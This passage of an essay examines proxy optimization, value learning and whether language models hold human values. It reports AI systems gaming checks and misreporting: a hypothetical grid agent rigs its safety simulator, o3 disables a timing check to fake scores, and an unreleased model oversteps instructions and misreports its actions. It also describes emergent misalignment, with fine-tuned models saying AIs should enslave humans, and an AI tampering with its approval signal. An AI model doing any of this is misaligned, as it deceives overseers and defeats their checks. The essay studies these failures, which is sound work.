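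One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, summarised the result roughly as saying that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space of outcomes contains an arbitrarily bad region. This understates the theorem, which also shows that the robot ends up in the bad region. But the reviewer was right that the theorem can predict an unlimited disaster only if the model allows for one. In its overall assessment, NeurIPS also recorded a concern about how well the results apply to current systems.

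In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows how the argument can fail. Suppose there are two good things, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is x + y, and resources limit the world to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True utility then drops from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, but beauty cannot fall far enough for the theorem to apply. Neth also points out that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

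He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. This condition is easier to believe than compactness, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that no gain elsewhere could make up for the loss.

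The mother's life seems to be an attribute of this kind, since no distance from the building compensates for her death. Comparing the outcome with today is awkward, because the fire may kill her if nobody acts. Neth's weaker condition, Minimal Balance, fits better. It requires only that the best possible states keep some attribute missing from the wish above its minimum, and a state in which she lives surely does. In that case, a machine that fully maximizes distance will miss the best outcome, though the result may be no worse than what the fire would have done.

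Both versions depend on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. In a burning building, this is mostly false. Destroying every copy of a Bach fugue would not move the mother any farther from the building, so a distance-maximizer of modest power has no reason to do it. The assumption becomes more plausible as the machine becomes more powerful, because paper, concert halls and musicians are all made of matter that it could use for something else. The fragility claim is therefore much more plausible for a superintelligence than for a genie of modest power.

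Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided people would welcome the change it measures in those circumstances. In the second, people keep replacing the proxy as conditions change, which works as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move faster than they can react. Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. He suggests a less ambitious policy of stopping when things start to get worse. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving, but the user of the Outcome Pump doesn't have time to do it.

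### How large a safe wish must be

Mentioning every value is not enough either, according to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post on work by Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research. They consider an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people but may weigh them differently, such as a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one possible weighting, the agent's best plan gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In general, some weighting leads to the outcome people would rank worst among those where no attribute can rise without another falling.

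They also consider an agent whose values match human values almost everywhere. For any margin of error, they can construct a function that passes the test and still leads to disaster under unlimited optimization. They take the human value function and add a very thin spike at the worst possible state. A random check will almost certainly miss the spike, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

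These results show what could happen, but not how likely it is. The researchers admit that the spiked function is unnatural, and a real training process might never produce anything like it. One could treat simpler functions as more likely, but the researchers report that the probability of catastrophe can then be made arbitrarily high or low by changing the programming language used to measure simplicity.

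The closest thing to a proof of Yudkowsky's line about the smallest safe wish comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how many bits of information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, W)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. V is the lowest value that counts as safe. W is roughly the value to expect from optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus a margin for its variation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because any single safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to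 cover a long list of alternatives.

With invented values of V = 0.5, W = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing just one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which come to terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

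The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other. Learning that the user doesn't want their mother blown up would then reveal nothing about whether they want her burned. Such values would form a random string, so the theorem comes close to assuming the incompressibility that Yudkowsky's critics dispute. A second version groups outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent of each other. Real preferences have much more structure, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work.

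Their account of patching does not depend on the exact number. They imagine an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns a high score for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer who foresaw either trick could forbid it, but it is hard to foresee them all, as it was for the person who kept adding conditions to the wish about the fire.

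Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximize its objective outright, they penalize it for straying from a harmless default way of behaving. The resulting probabilities have the form

P_new(policy) ∝ P_default(policy) × e^(λ × score)

where λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. This is the Outcome Pump's formula again, with a survival probability that rises exponentially with the score. They show that however little information the objective contains, some objective and some value of λ give better results than the default, as long as some of the default policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't supply a way to find that value. The pump's user would have to decide how steeply to reward distance before seeing what any given setting does.

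## Whether values can be taught instead of written down

Someone who has given up on drafting a perfect wish might want to raise an AI the way parents raise a child. Parents treat the child kindly, set some limits, and usually end up with a decent adult, without writing out their morality. Yudkowsky had often heard this proposal, and he answers it in *Detached Lever Fallacy*.

### The lever and the machinery

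The title comes from a science fiction show that Yudkowsky never saw but heard about at a convention. The heroes have to steer around asteroids, while the aliens' ships dematerialize and fly through them. After the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain finds a lever, pries it off and carries it home. From then on his own ship can dematerialize too.

A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks AI programmers made the captain's mistake when they filled databases with entries such as "apple is a fruit". If you write "apple" to another person, the letters trigger everything their brain can do with apples, such as recognizing one from an unfamiliar angle or picking it up. The database contains only the letters. People overlook the machinery because it is always running, while the word comes and goes. Yudkowsky claims only that typing the word won't give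 a computer this machinery, not that a computer could never have it.

Yudkowsky thinks a kind upbringing is also a lever, and supports this with an example from biology. An animal that always grows thick fur needs genes for fur. An animal that grows it only in cold weather needs those genes, a way of sensing cold, and a mechanism linking the two. Somebody who watches the second animal may think the cold alone produces the fur, even though this animal needs more genetic machinery than the first.

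Yudkowsky argues that a child who becomes kind because its parents were kind has inherited a complicated conditional response. Natural selection could have favoured that response because returning kindness is often advantageous in a tribe. Children also do more than copy what they are given. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages go on to speak a creole, a full language with a grammar that the jumble lacked. A lizard sent to college would learn nothing because it lacks the inherited capacity to learn from the lessons, and a paperclip maximizer raised by loving parents would likewise remain a paperclip maximizer.

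Yudkowsky adds that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on good parents, so anyone who can't program the first can't program the second. This step is weaker than the rest. The fur example works because the animal has one fixed response, and the genes for it have to be there either way. A learning system can take most of its content from outside. A camera is more complicated than a blank sheet of paper, but it doesn't need a built-in copy of everything it will photograph. Yudkowsky grants that some information has to come from the environment, but says the hard part is building a system that turns it into the right result.

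He also assumes that somebody has to write the response by hand. He asks whether programmers will write, "line by line", the code that makes an AI resent its low status, and says an AI would need explicit programming to react that way. That was a natural assumption in 2008. Developers of today's language models write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody writes the individual responses. This weakens the argument that an AI won't have a humanlike reaction unless a programmer chose to include it. But training may still produce reactions the developers didn't want.

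### Are human values learned too?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave a more direct reply in 2022 with what they called shard theory. They argued that people learn most of their values from experience and a fairly simple set of inborn rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend smiling at you. Your brain's reward system responds, and your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. After enough repetitions you have a "shard", an influence on your decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, a value such as friendship is made of shards.

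Turner also argued that it must work this way. Researchers struggle to find where a trained neural network stores its concept of a tree, even when they can inspect the whole network. Hardwiring a fear of death would be harder, because the genome would have to specify in advance where a brain will store the concept of death, which each brain learns for itself. So the genome probably can't attach fear directly to that concept. It can attach rewards only to simpler signals, such as sweetness or pain, and the fear of death has to develop from these through learning.

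If that is right, the machinery that makes a child kind may be much simpler than Yudkowsky suggests, and training an AI might do something similar. Pope's interviewer in AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, says the theory focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

The theory is still a conjecture about people. A later review of the psychology, *shard theory is it true for humans*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known forms of learning such as conditioning. But the review also says that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which might make human values less dependent on particular situations. Even if people have only a few inborn rewards, those rewards still had to evolve. A smile has to be rewarding, directly or through something else, before anyone can learn friendship from it. Pope and Turner's reply therefore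 leaves developers with the question of what values a given set of rewards and experiences will produce, which they can at least study by experiment.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Language models have since provided many such experiments, and people disagree sharply about how to read them, partly because an AI could "have" human values in at least three senses. It might *represent* them, meaning it contains a good model of what people would approve of. It might give people usable *judgements* about outcomes. Or the values might *move* it, meaning they determine what it does. A con artist represents a victim's values very well without being moved by them, and won't give honest judgements on request either.

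Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI had treated value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, as a serious difficulty in its own right, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to be well on the way to solving it. You could describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be confused about what humans want, and he said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

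Barnett took the standard of an ordinary person's judgement, which may seem low for a machine that might run the world, from Yudkowsky's own essay. There, the difficulty of a safe wish lies in "all the judgments you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn our values, because nobody can write them out from scratch. That rules out some very naive plans, but it doesn't help much in judging how hard alignment is, because all the leading systems learn from data anyway.

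There is evidence for both sides' accounts of what MIRI used to think. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", a worry about judgement. But in an abstract from the same line of work, he warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. MIRI seems to have expected both problems. A colleague of Yudkowsky's also acknowledged that the two of them had not expected such fluent language models before AI could match people at general science.

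### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky replied that putting something into an AI's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had only ever talked about preferences. He said better predictions help in the way that smooth ball bearings would help you build a perpetual motion machine.

Yudkowsky's May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* relies on the same distinction. He points out that the essay's example isn't an AI, and that the complexity of human values matters to his larger argument because it affects how much a superintelligence would have to *want*.

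The essay's wording fits this reading, since the Outcome Pump has no mind that could misunderstand anyone. The claim that the essay has nothing to do with giving instructions to an AI is harder to accept, because Yudkowsky wrote it to prepare readers for an essay about what to program into a superintelligence. In the comments in 2007, he warned that a strong enough pump could be used to wish for stronger pumps, setting off an explosion of power that trial and error could not control. One reviewer of Barnett's post called the disclaimer implausible and said people should admit they had changed their minds since 2007. Whether the argument about wanting is sound matters more than what Yudkowsky privately meant.

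Barnett thought that a usable judging function would also help make an AI want the right things, because making it care about the output of a particular function is easier than making it care about everything people value. Yudkowsky answered that you can't connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to take some physical form. Suppose it is a person who presses a button when they approve. An AI that experiments to find out what really controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to press it. Barnett replied that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that supervisors can use other AI tools to keep watch, so they could stay in control and give accurate rewards. They disagreed partly about how capable the AI would be. Barnett's answer is convincing for an AI that its supervisors can check, but Yudkowsky had in mind one too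 capable for that.

Soares raised the separate problem of whether the judgements are good enough. He didn't dispute that GPT-4 knows to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when the car has a flat tyre. But he argued that answers to ordinary dilemmas don't contain what a superintelligence would need to know about which futures are worth building. He thought people can't state that directly either, though careful people might get there indirectly, such as by telling the AI to work out what they would want after long reflection. Small flaws in a language model's picture of human reflection could then grow into large differences in the result. When Barnett asked him to predict something people could do here that models would not soon be able to do, Soares said that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with the indirect approach by itself.

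### Do models already do what people mean?

About a year after his post, Barnett reviewed it and made a stronger claim. He recalled that around 2015, people who worried about AI imagined a machine that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme. Language models mostly don't behave that way, and usually carry out what a person meant by an instruction. This claim is about how models act as well as how they judge, so it is harder to dismiss by saying that they merely understand what people mean.

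Other commenters made the same point. One asked what anyone could have observed inside GPT-4 to justify saying that it only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another noted that children seem to learn morals partly by predicting how people will react and letting those predictions guide them, so predicting and caring may not be clearly separate in humans either.

The best answer came from a commenter who accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, at least in the sense that matters for how they act. He said the question was whether much more powerful systems would care *robustly*. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in unfamiliar situations, and keep doing so when people set the system to pursue a goal much harder and for much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the website for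 their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* They allow that some drives vaguely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence, but add that "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target."

Another counterexample, though a trivial one, came from a commenter who asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that doesn't rhyme, and got rhymes. In a separate conversation, the model could identify which words rhymed. An older and much weaker model, which had not been through the same training on human ratings, wrote unrhymed verse without difficulty. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to rhyme when told not to. Neither a lack of understanding nor a literal reading of the instruction explains the failure.

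### Does complexity add anything?

Two commenters on the Outcome Pump essay discussed why it would matter how complicated the right thing is if the whole difficulty is making an AI care about it.

One set out the argument as he understood it. Training will give an advanced AI some goal or other, and nobody knows how to steer which one. Without steering, simple goals are likelier than complicated ones. Human values are complicated, so the AI probably won't have them. The other replied that the conclusion follows without the premise about complexity. If a goal takes N bits to specify and training in effect picks goals at random, the chance of getting that goal is roughly

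P ≈ 2^(−N)

With N = 30, this is already about one in a billion. A thirty-bit morality would be extremely short, so even simple human values would hardly have been safer.

Complexity matters again if developers have *some* control. Suppose they can fix m of the N bits and leave the rest to chance. Then

P ≈ 2^(−(N − m))

If m is 25, a 30-bit goal has a 1 in 32 chance, while a 1,000-bit goal has a 1 in 2^975 chance. So the complexity of value matters only when people can aim an AI's goals a little but not precisely. If they can't aim at all, they fail whatever the goal is, and if they can aim at anything they can describe or point to, complicated goals are no worse than simple ones.

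The right value of N also depends on what the AI already knows. Another commenter proposed counting only the bits needed to pick out a goal *given* the AI's model of the world. A language model has learned an enormous amount about people, so "what humans value" may take very few extra bits. But "what humans give a thumbs-up to" may take even fewer, and the two goals earn the same rewards until the AI finds something that looks good to people but isn't. This seems to be the strongest version of the worry that survives Barnett's argument. It no longer depends on human values taking many bits to write down, only on there being a similar goal that earns the same rewards in training.

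It also predicts a different disaster from the one in the burning building. As a commenter pointed out, an AI that behaves well only while people have power over it would rescue the mother exactly as her child wished, but might not rescue her at all once it no longer needed to please anyone.

### Small lessons with large effects

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" come closest to testing what an upbringing does to a language model. Jan Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, after further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security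 class, although the code was the same.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeats the experiment by training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

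The researchers then tried to reverse the effects of the harmful training. Before that training, they had found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty. Pushing the retrained model's activity in that direction, by two methods, raised its honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than where it started. Misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. So the harmful training seems to have left the model's representation of honesty intact while changing how much honesty affected its behavior. That supports Yudkowsky's distinction between representing a value and being motivated by it, in a system where researchers can measure both.

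These results are awkward for his lever argument in one respect, however, because nobody wrote code to make a model turn hostile after being trained on bad financial advice. That response came from training on human text. But he was right that the effect of a lesson depends on the system that receives it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the training by looking at its internal activity on those questions beforehand. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

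### Cheating, a constitution and a cancelled release

Emergent misalignment requires somebody to feed a model bad data, but models have also ignored what people meant after ordinary commercial training. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. Asked to write a faster program, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the timing check. On a broader set of tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs, probably because it usually couldn't see how the scoring worked. When METR's staff asked models about such tricks, the models could explain that users wouldn't want them, but they had used them anyway. Barnett's "usually" still holds, since most runs involved no cheating, but the cheating was concentrated where a high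 score was easiest to fake.

Anthropic has made the most explicit attempt to teach values in prose. In January 2026 it published a constitution of more than 20,000 words for its model Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have and explains why, because the company prefers good judgement to a long list of rules. Such a document can work on Claude because Claude has already learned from human writing what words like "honesty" and "care" refer to. It could not have worked as a wish to the Outcome Pump, which lacks that knowledge.

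The constitution therefore relies on the progress in representation and judgement that Barnett described. It is much less certain that reading about good values, and training on examples based on them, will make a model act on those values. Anthropic doesn't take this for granted, so for now it asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values, in case the training has gone wrong in ways Claude can't see.

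OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It dropped the release over safety concerns from internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) summarized reports that the tests showed the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

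Neither fault looks much like a failure to represent human values. Without knowing how often they occurred, one can't rule out that the model sometimes misread its instructions or made honest mistakes about its own work. Still, people had complained for years that AI would follow their instructions too literally, and this model was apparently doing things they had neither asked for nor intended. OpenAI could at least test the model and withhold it, which the Outcome Pump's user could not do. That protection works only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it would outside them.
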